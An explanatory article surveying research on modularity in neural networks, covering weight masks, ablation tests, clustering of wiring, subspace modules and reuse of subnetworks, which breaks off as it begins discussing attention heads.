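# Recombining Parts of Trained Neural Networks Without Retraining

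## What a module is, and what "without retraining" means

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring how wrong the output is, and adjusting each weight slightly to reduce the error. This is slow and expensive for a large model, and most people then use the finished network whole. Some researchers instead cut out, skip, repeat or replace individual parts, or join several in a new order, and then run the result without changing the weights any further.

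Programmers routinely recombine parts of programs because they write code in pieces meant for reuse. Training, not a programmer, sets a neural network's weights, so there is no guarantee that the network contains reusable pieces.

### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A neuron in such a network multiplies each of several numbers by a weight, adds the products, and passes the total through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In networks for images, the weights come in small groups called convolution kernels, each of which scans the picture for one local feature. A layer's activity is the set of outputs of all its neurons for one input, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

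Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a plain layer of neurons, which works on each token separately. Studies that rearrange transformers usually count the whole block as one layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's original numbers. A layer f therefore turns the stream x into x + f(x), and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

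Every layer takes in and gives out a list of the same length, so a model can still compute an output if layer 20 runs before layer 12, or runs twice. That output may be poor, though. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested repeating and skipping different blocks of layers in one model, and accuracy collapsed when the block straddled layer 6.

Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space of the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Two models could therefore compute identical answers in differently rotated spaces, and a layer moved from one to the other would act on the wrong directions.

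The standard forward pass runs every layer once, in the order used in training. In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) write the alternatives as lists of layer numbers, or programs of layers. For a five-layer model, the standard forward pass is (0, 1, 2, 3, 4), while (0, 1, 1, 2, 4) repeats layer 1 and skips layer 3.

### What counts as a module

In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no agreed definition of modularity. Some fields define it by whether the parts interact little or each have a specialty, and others by whether people can reuse, combine or replace the parts. A network can have some of these properties without the others, which causes much confusion.

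For recombination, a module is usefully defined as a part of a network that carries out one function and can be handled separately from the rest. Decomposition means finding or cutting out modules in a trained network, such as by cutting a digit classifier into ten parts, one per digit. Recomposition means putting modules into a new arrangement and running it without further training.

A module can also be a set of weights or a subspace of the network's activity. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, look for modules among the weights, because two functions can share a neuron and still use different weights. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, allow a module to be a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of activity. Suppose one neuron outputs p + q and another outputs p −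 q, where one function needs only p and another needs only q. Switching off either neuron damages both functions. But the sum of the two outputs depends only on p, and their difference depends only on q, so the two modules are directions that don't match either neuron. Removing the difference deletes q and leaves p intact.

### Designed and emergent modules

Some networks are designed with modules. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a system that answers questions about pictures by assembling a new network for each question, using a grammar parser to determine the layout. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts the region of interest upward from the circles, a fourth finds where that region overlaps the red shapes, and a fifth converts the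 overlap into a yes or no. The designers fixed the type of input and output for each module, but the modules learned their functions by being trained together. For example, the module labelled "cat" learned to find cats without being programmed to do so.

These parts worked in unfamiliar arrangements. On a synthetic set of questions about coloured shapes, a version trained without any six-module questions got 89.7% of the six-module questions right. The version trained with them got 85.2% right, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 61.7%.

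Mixtures of experts are a more widely used design. They replace the plain layer of neurons in each block with many small ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The models in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) use 8 out of 128. In a standard model of this type, the experts specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation rather than subjects like law or chemistry, and a single task ends up using most of them. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, the standard model's scores on subject tests dropped by about 10 points. They also trained a model with the same architecture but required all tokens of a document to choose their experts from a shared pool. This model lost about 1 point under the same cut. A group of weights is therefore a module only if training has given it a function that can be separated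 from the rest of the network.

Emergent modularity is modular structure that arises during training without being designed into the network. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report it in six language models, where language and three kinds of reasoning (formal, social and physical) depend on largely different neurons. The training objective did not penalise using many neurons at once. The shared-pool model is only partly emergent. Nobody assigned a subject to any expert, but the rule favoured grouping, so the resulting groups are poor evidence about what ordinary training produces.

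### How a weight mask is learned

To find an emergent module, researchers often pick out its weights with a weight mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps some weights and switches off the others without changing their values. The remaining weights form a subnetwork. A network with a million weights has 2 to the power of a million possible masks, which is too many to try, so an algorithm has to learn a good one.

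Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, give every weight a score. In each layer the weights with the top k percent of scores stay on. The computer runs this subnetwork on examples of the task, measures the error, and adjusts only the scores. For a weight w that connects a sending neuron to a receiving one, the score s changes as follows:

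s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · Z · w

Here α is the step size, Z is the output of the sending neuron, and ∂L/∂I is the rate at which the error L changes with the receiving neuron's input I. The score goes up if the weight's contribution, Z · w, moves that input in the direction that lowers the error.

A weight is either on or off, so a tiny change in its score normally changes nothing, and the true gradient is zero. The algorithm therefore ignores the cut-off when it computes the adjustment. As a result, weights that are currently off also receive new scores and can be turned back on.

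The same procedure can be run on a trained network. *Ex uno plures* (2021) keeps the trained weights fixed and starts each score at the weight's value, scaled by the largest weight in the layer. Csordás and colleagues use a variant with no fixed k. Each weight has a probability of staying on, initially 0.9, and a penalty lowers that probability for weights the task does not need. They require mask values to be exactly 0 or 1 because values in between could rescale the weights and so change the function the mask is meant to reveal.

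A learned mask can build a module rather than discover one. Ramanujan and colleagues took a large image network with random weights, which held no skill to discover, and found a subnetwork in it that matched a smaller trained network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018), in *Piggyback*, explicitly used masks as a form of training. They taught a fixed network new tasks, storing one bit per weight for each task.

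So a subnetwork that performs well is weak evidence by itself. A better check is ablation, which means switching off a part and seeing which abilities suffer. This is easy with a mask, since one can invert it and run everything except the subnetwork. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) repeated their mask training on random networks as a control, and still found subnetworks that computed one chosen subtask and not the other. Removing a real module should impair the chosen subtask and spare the other. Removing these subnetworks instead reduced performance on every task to chance in an image network, and in a small language model it often impaired the other subtask and spared the chosen one.

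### Four tests

Papers that report modules may have run any of four tests, and it matters a great deal which one.

- Separation: removing the part harms one function only. Han and colleagues disabled the neurons most important to one task and saw accuracy fall by 25.9% on other tasks of the same domain, against 2.5% on tasks from different domains.
- Reuse: the same part serves the same subtask in different tasks or places. A network that must output both a + b and c + d, an example from Csordás and colleagues, passes if one set of weights does both additions.
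- Recomposition: the parts work in a new arrangement. A language model passes if it still answers correctly when some of its layers run twice, as in the programs of Li and colleagues.
- Exchange: the part works in another network. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) replaces modules with ones cut from networks trained on other datasets.

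Saha and colleagues take a stricter form of separation, called double dissociation, from neuroscience. Removing part A must harm only function A, and removing part B must harm only function B. The first result alone could simply mean that function A is easier to break than function B.

Passing one test implies little about passing the next, as a small invented network illustrates. The network takes a number x and performs two tasks, computing 2x + 1 and 2x − 3. For x = 5, the correct answers are 11 and 7.

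The first version of the network has two doublers, one for each task. Removing the doubler for 2x + 1 drops that answer to 1 but leaves the other answer at 7. This version passes the separation test but fails the reuse test, because it does the same doubling in two places.

If the network is rebuilt with a single doubler that reads its input from wire 1 and writes the result to wire 2, both tasks can reuse that doubler by reading wire 2. Removing the doubler then harms both tasks, so "function" in the separation test has to mean the subtask, doubling, and not the whole task. This network fails the recomposition test when the doubler is run twice to compute 4x. With an input of 5, the second run reads 5 from wire 1 again and writes 10 to wire 2, but the right answer is 20.

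Suppose every part now reads its input from one shared wire and writes its result back to the same wire. Recomposition then works. For x = 5, doubling twice gives 20 and adding one before doubling gives 12, both correct. Now suppose a second network, trained separately on the same tasks, stores every number at a tenth of its size and multiplies by ten at the end. If the "add one" part is moved into this network, the wire holds 0.5 for x = 5, then 1.0 after doubling and 2.0 after the transplanted part, so the network outputs 20 instead of 11. The doubling part would still work if moved, because doubling works at any scale. One part of a network can therefore pass the exchange test while another part of the same network fails it.

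Csordás and colleagues caution that a network can combine parts properly while keeping two copies of the same part, so failing a test of reuse does not rule out recomposition.

### Where training can enter

Training can happen when someone makes the network, finds the parts, or joins them, so "without retraining" may not describe the whole process.

All trained networks have been through training before they are cut up, but only some were trained with later cutting in mind. In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers to be split by class. They added two penalties to the usual error. One grows when pictures of the same class use different kernels (low cohesion), and the other grows when different classes use the same kernels (high coupling). Training this way produced cleaner modules, which kept 14.58% of the kernels on average, compared with 56.76%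 for an earlier tool that cuts up ordinary trained networks.

Finding the parts often takes training too. A learned mask doesn't change the weights, but it contains one learned bit for each of them, which was enough for Mallya and colleagues to add new tasks. Other methods find the parts without training. Wang and colleagues rank experts by how much weight the router gives them on a few sample questions, and a single worked example can be enough.

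Transfer learning, the usual way to reuse a network, retrains it on the new task after any change to its structure. When researchers say that they recombine parts without retraining, they usually mean only that they don't retrain the network after joining the parts. The claim can be true even if the system needed special training to make and more training to take apart.

Some cases are borderline because the original model stays fixed but another part of the system is trained. Li and colleagues freeze every weight of a language model and run its layers in new orders. To choose an order for each question quickly, they train a small separate network that predicts which layers to skip and which to repeat.

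## Are different functions kept apart inside a network?

Researchers look for separation either in a network's wiring or in its behaviour. To study the wiring, they need only the weights, which they search for groups of neurons that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. They study behaviour through ablation, which means disabling parts of the network and measuring how its output changes. Wiring is easier to examine, but it is a poor guide to function.

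### Dividing the wiring into groups

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treat a network as a graph in which every neuron is a node and every weight is an edge between two neurons in neighbouring layers. The strength of an edge is the absolute value of the weight, so a large negative weight counts as a strong connection. They divide the neurons into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ, and measure how cleanly the graph divides with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

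n-cut = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Here W(X) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X. Each neuron in the group also has a total strength across all its edges, and vol(X) is the sum of these totals.

Suppose a network has four neurons, with a and c in one layer and b and d in the next. The edges a–b and c–d have strength 4, while a–d and c–b have strength 1. If a and b form one group and c and d the other, each group has a volume of 10 and edges with a total strength of 2 leaving it, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. Grouping a with d and b with c instead gives 8/10 + 8/10 = 1.6. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, which is 20% for the good grouping and 80% for the bad one.

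Nobody can try every grouping of a real network, so Filan and colleagues use an approximate method called spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups. A network with a few large weights and many tiny ones may divide fairly cleanly wherever those weights are. They therefore check whether the trained network divides more cleanly than copies of it, usually 50, whose weights have been shuffled within each layer.

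Simple layered networks trained on handwritten digits were usually more separated into groups of neurons than their shuffled copies were. After pruning removed 90% of the weights, an average of 74.0% of a group's connection strength led out of the group, compared with 76.5% in the shuffled copies. Training with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step, widened the gap, with 69.6% leading out compared with 77.1% in the shuffled copies. All ten networks trained with dropout had a lower percentage than any of their 50 shuffled copies. But most of the connection strength still crossed between groups, and an earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes such networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

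The result also depends on the type of network. None of 40 small convolutional networks beat all their shuffled copies after pruning. Six large networks trained on ImageNet each beat at least 99 of 100 copies, though sometimes by very little. In ResNet-50, for example, the figures were 34.4% and 34.9%.

These groups could be a side effect of adjusting weights many thousands of times, whether or not the network learns anything. To test this, Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which was too many to memorise. Accuracy stayed at chance even after 1,000 passes through the data, and no network was more clearly divided into groups than every one of its shuffled copies. With only 3,000 noise images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label. All ten were more clearly divided than their shuffled copies, by about the same margin as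 networks trained on real digits.

So the groups form as a network learns. But they also formed when the network learned noise labels, which followed no rule and so gave it no subtasks to keep apart. It is therefore risky to assume that the groups in other networks correspond to subtasks.

Two further experiments gave conflicting evidence. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in one picture and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum. A network can do this by reading each half separately and combining the results at the end. These networks came out about 6 percentage points below their shuffled copies, compared with 1 point when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. This difference would be expected if groups reflected separate computations. They then trained networks on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines, expecting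 different regions to specialise in each kind of picture and the graph to divide more cleanly than for either kind alone. Instead, the n-cut fell between the values for digits and for lines.

### Separate wiring without separate functions

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built separate groups of neurons into a network and checked whether each group took on its own function. They call the separation of the wiring "structural modularity" and the separation of functions "functional modularity".

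One network has two groups of 25 neurons, and each group receives an image of one handwritten digit. The network must output one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether their sum is odd or even. Each group could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other group only one bit of information, whether that digit is odd or even.

Every neuron connects to all the others in its group, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the groups exists. The share of all connections that lie inside a group is then 1/(1 + p). With connections placed at random, half would lie inside a group, and the standard measure of structural modularity, Q, is the difference:

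Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when the groups are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when there are no connections between them. At p = 0.1, Q is 0.41, which is very modular by the usual standards.

To measure function, Béna and Goodman froze the trained network and trained a separate small network to read each digit from one group's activity. A specialised group's activity contains information about its own digit and little about the other. They also switched off one group at a time, and compared a group's activity when one digit stayed the same and the other changed. By all these measures, the groups were only weakly specialised even when Q was above 0.4. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Béna and Goodman conclude in the preprint that structural modularity does not guarantee specialisation "except at extreme levels".

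A likely reason is that even at p = 0.1, there are still about 62 connections in each direction, enough to carry much more than one bit. The training also does nothing to discourage a group from using what it receives.

Specialisation was also stronger when resources were scarcer, with fewer neurons in each group or fewer connections between groups. It was weaker when the two digits tended to match, because one digit then helped predict the other. Specialisation could also change while the network was running. In Béna and Goodman's densely connected networks, it dropped as soon as the groups began to communicate, so a group may look like a module at one step and not at the next.

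These results come from small networks trained on one artificial task, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that cleanly separated wiring doesn't guarantee separate functions.

### Looking beyond single neurons

Conversely, a network can keep its functions apart even when no grouping of neurons reveals it, because a module can be a subspace. Saha and colleagues therefore look for separation using three kinds of map, each of which includes the previous kind as a special case.

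- A permutation only reorders the neurons. It finds modules made of whole neurons.
- A rotation turns the space of activity, so that each new axis can be a mixture of neurons. The axes stay at right angles.
- A bounded invertible linear map can also stretch the space and tilt the axes towards each other. The bound limits how much more it may stretch one direction than another.

Separating two functions sometimes requires axes that are not perpendicular. Suppose one function needs p and another needs q, but one neuron outputs p + q and another outputs q. Subtracting the second output from the first recovers p, so the signals can be separated. However, the directions that carry p and q are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can align them with two perpendicular axes.

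For each pair of tasks, A and B, Saha and colleagues keep the network's weights fixed throughout and learn a matrix M that turns the activity h into z = Mh. They split z into a block for task A, a block for task B and a remainder, and train M so that a simple readout from each block gives the right answers for its own task. To ablate a block during a new trial, at every step they apply M, set that block to zero, undo the map and let the network continue.

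They score the result with a double dissociation index:

index = max( min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0 )

S₁ and S₂ are the accuracy lost on each task when its own block is removed, and C₁ and C₂ are the accuracy lost when the other task's block is removed. The index uses the smaller of S₁ and S₂ and the larger of C₁ and C₂, so both halves of the dissociation must hold, meaning that removing each block hurts its own task more than the other task. If the larger C exceeds the smaller S, the index is 0.

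One experiment used ten recurrent networks, which process input step by step and feed their own activity back in. They received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which one to report. Intact, the networks were about 87% accurate on both. Removing the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 50.8%, roughly chance, and left colour accuracy at 83.6%. Removing the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and left motion accuracy at 84.6%. The intended losses are therefore 0.364 for motion and 0.314 for colour, and the unintended losses are 0.036 for colour and 0.026 for motion. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger unintended loss, or 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

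In another experiment, Saha and colleagues used networks trained on 11 tasks at once and compared two tasks that have little in common. One was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is near zero when their total input is negative and grows without limit when it is positive. Others used tanh neurons, whose output stays between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers had found clear groups of specialised neurons in softplus networks but none in tanh networks.

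| Networks and tasks | Single neurons | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | near 0 | near 0 | 0.28 |

With tanh neurons, the usual test of switching off neurons would have missed a separation that appears after a rotation. This separation is less clean than with softplus neurons, where even single neurons score 0.59.

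### Does the map find the separation or create it?

Searching over more flexible maps gives more chances to find a separation. These networks have 256 neurons, and a rotation in 256 dimensions has 32,640 free parameters. Saha and colleagues also start the search for a linear map from the rotation they already found, and keep whichever version does best on a stand-in for the index. The rise from 0.37 to 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that the tanh networks use tilted directions. The rise from 0.00 to 0.37 is harder to dismiss, but it needs controls.

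Saha and colleagues ran several controls on the motion and colour networks, where the learned maps averaged 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of stretching averaged 0.0009, but this is a weak comparison because a random direction among 256 dimensions will rarely line up with anything the network uses. They also shuffled the correct answers and learned the maps again, which gave 0.010. This rules out the possibility that the search produces a dissociation whatever it is trained on, but shuffled answers also leave it nothing real to find.

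Pairs of overlapping tasks make a better control. Reporting the stronger of two stimuli is part of reporting it after a delay, so a network that shares computation between these tasks should show no double dissociation. Here the search for a linear map is trained on real answers and has just as much freedom. Even with the most favourable settings for the map, the index for this pair was 0.000 in tanh networks and 0.052 in softplus networks. A flexible map evidently can't produce a double dissociation for every pair of tasks.

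Besides two separable task blocks, the motion and colour networks had a good deal of machinery that served both tasks. When Saha and colleagues removed everything except the two task blocks, accuracy fell to about 72% on both tasks.

The evidence from image and language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that content and style in images, and syntax and meaning in sentences, can be separated "under subspace ablation", but neither their main experiments nor their appendix contains an ablation of these models. They tested the models by retrieval instead. For the image model Swin-Base, they rendered 100 scenes in 100 artistic styles, learned one subspace for content and another for style, and looked up each picture's nearest neighbours in both. With a linear map, neighbours in the style subspace shared the picture's style 16.1 times as often as neighbours in the content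 subspace. The ratio was 7.2 for a rotation and 1.1 for a reordering of neurons. When the labels were shuffled, the ratio stayed close to 1.

The information about style can therefore be isolated, but this doesn't show that the model uses that subspace, and only that subspace, to process style. In Saha and colleagues' motion and colour networks, a single direction predicted the motion evidence well and another did the same for colour, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A retrieval test could have picked out both directions as important. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests of the image and language models as a next step. Until someone runs them, the neuron ablations by Han and colleagues remain better evidence that language models keep functions apart.

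### What makes functions separate

If separation varies this much between networks, it may depend on how they are trained, perhaps including sparsity, the pressure to use few connections. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained small networks to compute five functions of the same two numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). They added an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the absolute size of each weight and pushes unneeded weights to zero. They estimated how much removing each weight would change each of the five answers, then scored how far the important weights concentrated on individual functions.

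In the deepest of three blocks of weights, the median score rose from 0.277 without the penalty to 0.883 with a fairly strong one. The first block stayed much less specialised, which makes sense if all five functions need the same early processing of the input. An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the square of each weight, had much less effect.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, provide a likely reason for the difference. They trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output was a separate function of one input, and added random noise to the neurons during training. For a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by:

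σ² · Σ w² · |h|^α

The sum runs over all weights w from hidden neurons to outputs, h is the activity of the neuron that sends the signal, σ sets the strength of the noise, and α controls how the noise grows with activity. If α is 0, the noise is constant and the extra error is the sum of the squared weights, which is an L2 penalty. Rotating the hidden space leaves that sum unchanged. A network that mixes all four signals across its neurons therefore incurs no larger penalty than one that keeps them apart, so training does not favor separate neurons.

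When noise grows with activity, mixing can become a disadvantage, because a neuron that carries several signals passes the noise from all of them to every output it feeds. In networks with three hidden layers, Qian and colleagues found four clean channels when α was 1 or 2 and none when it was 0. Noise alone wasn't enough, since a purely linear network stayed mixed even with α = 2. Stronger noise produced cleaner channels but larger errors, and the training data needed for modules to form grew exponentially with the number of independent functions.

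These channels are groups in both wiring and function, since no output in this task needs more than one input. In other tasks, the two kinds of group may not match. The L1 penalty separated functions well for Shi and colleagues, but it left the wiring less separated in the digit networks of Filan and colleagues. After pruning, 84% of the average group's connection strength led out of the group, compared with 23% in the shuffled copies. The results don't strictly conflict, because the tasks and the strength of the penalty differed, but anyone who looked only at the wiring would have concluded that the penalty destroys modules.

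Shi and colleagues also tried recombining their parts. To compute a(a + b), they ran the part for addition, converted its output back into the network's ordinary input format, and passed it to the part for multiplication together with a. With the two strongest penalties, this was at least as accurate as the full network, with no retraining. It also worked without any penalty, although the parts were then much larger, so recombining them here did not require a high degree of separation. However, this was an easy test, because the parts exchanged only finished answers, in a format the network was already trained to accept, and not internal signals.

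A third way to separate functions is to make groups of neurons compete. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (Rossigneux and Haroun, 2026) divides a layer of an image classifier into groups and, for each image, keeps only the most active group on. It adds two terms to the training objective: one rewards a clear winner for each image, and the other rewards using all the groups equally often. Without the second term, one group could win every time and receive all the training, which would increase its lead.

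The researchers did not specify which pictures each group should handle, but classes from the same broad category, such as breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as chance would predict. Accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. The number of groups and the competition between them were fixed in advance, so only the assignment of classes to groups emerged from training. The researchers contrast this with an earlier method that penalises connections between groups, which produced separate wiring but did not reliably make the groups more specialised.

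Rossigneux and Haroun also trained networks with the same competitive terms but kept every group on during training. These groups came to favour different classes too, but switching to one group per picture after training showed that they had come to depend on one another's output.

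## Does a network use the same part for the same subtask?

A neural network that needs addition in ten places could use one set of weights for all of them or learn a separate set for each. The evidence on which happens conflicts, partly because researchers have studied different kinds of network and haven't all tested the same thing.

### Two additions, two adders

Csordás and colleagues test for reuse and for specialisation (using different weights for different functions). They learn one weight mask per function in a trained network.

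Csordás and colleagues compare masks with two measures. Overlap is the number of weights that both masks keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. Containment is the number that both keep, divided by the number in the smaller mask. If one mask keeps weights 1 to 4 and another keeps weights 3 to 10, they share two weights, so the overlap is 2/10 and the containment is 2/4. Nobody knows how much overlap a good solution should have, so they rely mainly on accuracy. They run the network with only the weights inside a mask, or only the weights outside it, and test it on both functions.

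To test for specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the result, with an extra input to select the operation. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, which made it easy to share weights. The two masks shared weights in the first and last layers, but less in between. When a simple layered network ran with only its addition weights and was asked for a product, it tended to output the sum. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, tended to output nonsense, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

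The test of reuse required a network to compute both a + b and c + d. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs, but the numbers came from the same range, so one adder would be enough. A simple layered network can't put two pairs through one adder in a single pass, so it received one pair at a time. The LSTM works in several steps and could do the additions at the same time or one after the other.

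| Network | Weights left on | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| Layered | All the others | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All the others | 2% | 100% |

Guessing among 100 possible answers would be right 1% of the time. Even with every weight in the a + b mask removed, the networks still computed c + d almost perfectly, so they had learned addition twice. The result was almost the same when the LSTM received one pair after the other, which removed any advantage of doing both additions at once.

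These results are meaningful only if mask training can detect shared weights. To test this, Csordás and colleagues took a trained layered network and copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the middle layers handled both pairs identically. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

### Why a network might learn the same thing twice

To reuse an adder, a network has to move c and d to the adder's inputs, in the same format as a and b, and then send the result to a different output. An ordinary network has no separate mechanism for moving data, so the weights that move a number also transform it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that training rarely finds weights that move a number without changing its format.

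Spare capacity also seems to affect whether a network reuses weights. In another experiment, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled, with a different shuffle for each task. Each task needed only a new first layer to undo the shuffle, and the later layers could then serve every task. The weights that earlier tasks used were frozen, but later tasks could use them too. New tasks mostly took up free weights and shared the old ones only when the free ones ran out. The network was able to share far more in its later layers, but did so only when each new mask started with a high probability of keeping the old weights.

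A network can even have separate weights for particular combinations of words. SCAN is a set of commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into a series of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, then learned masks on only some of them. For one mask, the commands included "jump" only by itself but other verbs in combinations. Accuracy dropped sharply on the missing combinations, such as "jump twice". If the network had used one part for "jump" and another for "twice", the mask would have kept both, and the subnetwork could still have handled the command. In the LSTM's output layer, the mask had removed almost half the weights for the jump move.

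Lepori and colleagues point out that these masks were for selections of commands, not operations. Nobody looked for a part that performs "twice", so one might exist alongside the weights for particular combinations.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. Liu, Laux and colleagues report a result that fits this in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026). They applied similar masks to a network that steers a simulated underwater vehicle towards a crab, a shell or an octopus. All the tasks use the same inputs and outputs, plus a label that names the target. Of the weights that remained in use, 98.2% served every task and 1.5% were specific to one. About 85% of the specific weights were attached to the label inputs.

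However, this network steered rather badly and performed much the same whatever its target, so task-specific weights may have had little to do. A simpler network that collected coloured objects in a grid world is better evidence. Its subnetworks generally did best on their own colours, yet 96.8% of the weights in use served every task. But these tasks differ only in the target, so we can infer little from them about reuse between tasks that share only one step.

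### Subtasks inside a larger task

Lepori and colleagues looked for the parts of a single task. In each question, the network sees four images and picks the odd one out. In one version, three images show a shape inside and touching another shape, and the fourth breaks at least one of these conditions. "Inside" and "touching" are the two subtasks.

They first trained a network on the whole task, then froze it and learned a mask on questions where only "inside" mattered. They tested the subnetwork selected by the mask on questions from the original task that depended on "inside" and on others that depended on "touching". Then they inverted the mask and ran both tests on the rest of the network. If "inside" has its own module, the subnetwork should do better on "inside" and the rest better on "touching".

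Each of three tasks combined two of the subtasks "inside", "touching" and number of shapes. Lepori and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on these tasks. They left out a vision transformer because it never learned the tasks well enough. They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on sentences where a verb has to agree with its subject or a pronoun such as "himself" with its noun. The subtasks for these sentences were to tell whether each of the two words was singular or plural.

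The table counts the statistically significant results, with one possible result for each subtask in each task.

| Network | Subnetwork does better on its own subtask | Rest of the network does better on the other subtask | Removal has a different effect from removal in an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Wide ResNet50 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | not reported |
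| BERT-Small | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

In ResNet50, whether a subtask passed the removal test depended on what it was paired with. "Inside" and "touching" each passed when paired with the number of shapes, but "inside" failed when paired with "touching". Whether a subtask gets its own module therefore seems to depend on the whole task.

Lepori and colleagues also chose the settings for mask training in a way that favours finding modules. They tried many combinations and kept the one that best separated the two subtasks on validation questions. They then used the settings chosen for the trained networks on the untrained ones, so the comparison in the last column somewhat favours the trained networks.

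They examined one ResNet50 more closely by training three masks for each subtask. The masks for "inside" overlapped by at least 96% in every layer. The masks for number overlapped by only 13% to 52%, so quite different sets of weights could perform the same subtask, and it would be misleading to call any one of them the number module. In every layer, masks for different subtasks overlapped less than masks for the same subtask.

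When BERT-Small started from weights pretrained on general text, removing a subnetwork separated the subtasks more reliably, and results varied less between runs. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled images from the same tasks made no clear difference.

These results conflict less with those of Csordás and colleagues than they seem to. Lepori and colleagues tested for separation, and a network with two adders could pass that test. Their work makes it less likely that networks merely match inputs to memorised patterns, but it doesn't show that a network uses one part in several places.

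### Could mask training have built the part?

Mask training can build a working subnetwork out of random weights, as Ramanujan and colleagues showed for images. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) did the same for translation. They made each layer by applying a different mask to the same random weight matrix. The resulting network scored 29.45 on BLEU, a measure of agreement with human translations. With word representations from a trained model, it scored 34.14, or 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

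In Lepori and colleagues' control for this problem, subnetworks from trained and untrained ResNet50 networks did not differ significantly for any of the six subtasks. The subnetworks' better scores on their own subtasks are therefore almost no evidence that ResNet50 has modules, and the case for modules depends on the three subtasks that passed the removal test.

To test whether mask training had built a new computation, Csordás and colleagues masked only the early layers or only the late layers, rather than using untrained networks as a control. If it had, the masked layers would probably send signals that the unmasked layers couldn't use. Accuracy dropped only slightly in every case but one, a large network for the two additions with its early layers masked. In a smaller version of that network, accuracy again dropped only slightly.

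The objection also applies less to their main finding. Even if mask training built an adder for a + b out of spare weights, the weights that still computed c + d were the ones left over, which no training had selected for that purpose. It's hard to see how they could add so accurately unless the network already contained a second adder.

Liu and colleagues tested whether their subnetworks performed well, but did not repeat the procedure on untrained networks. The high overlap they found would be more convincing with that comparison.

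### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Researchers studying language models often look for circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. Many of these components are attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from some of the earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers say the head attends to those earlier tokens.

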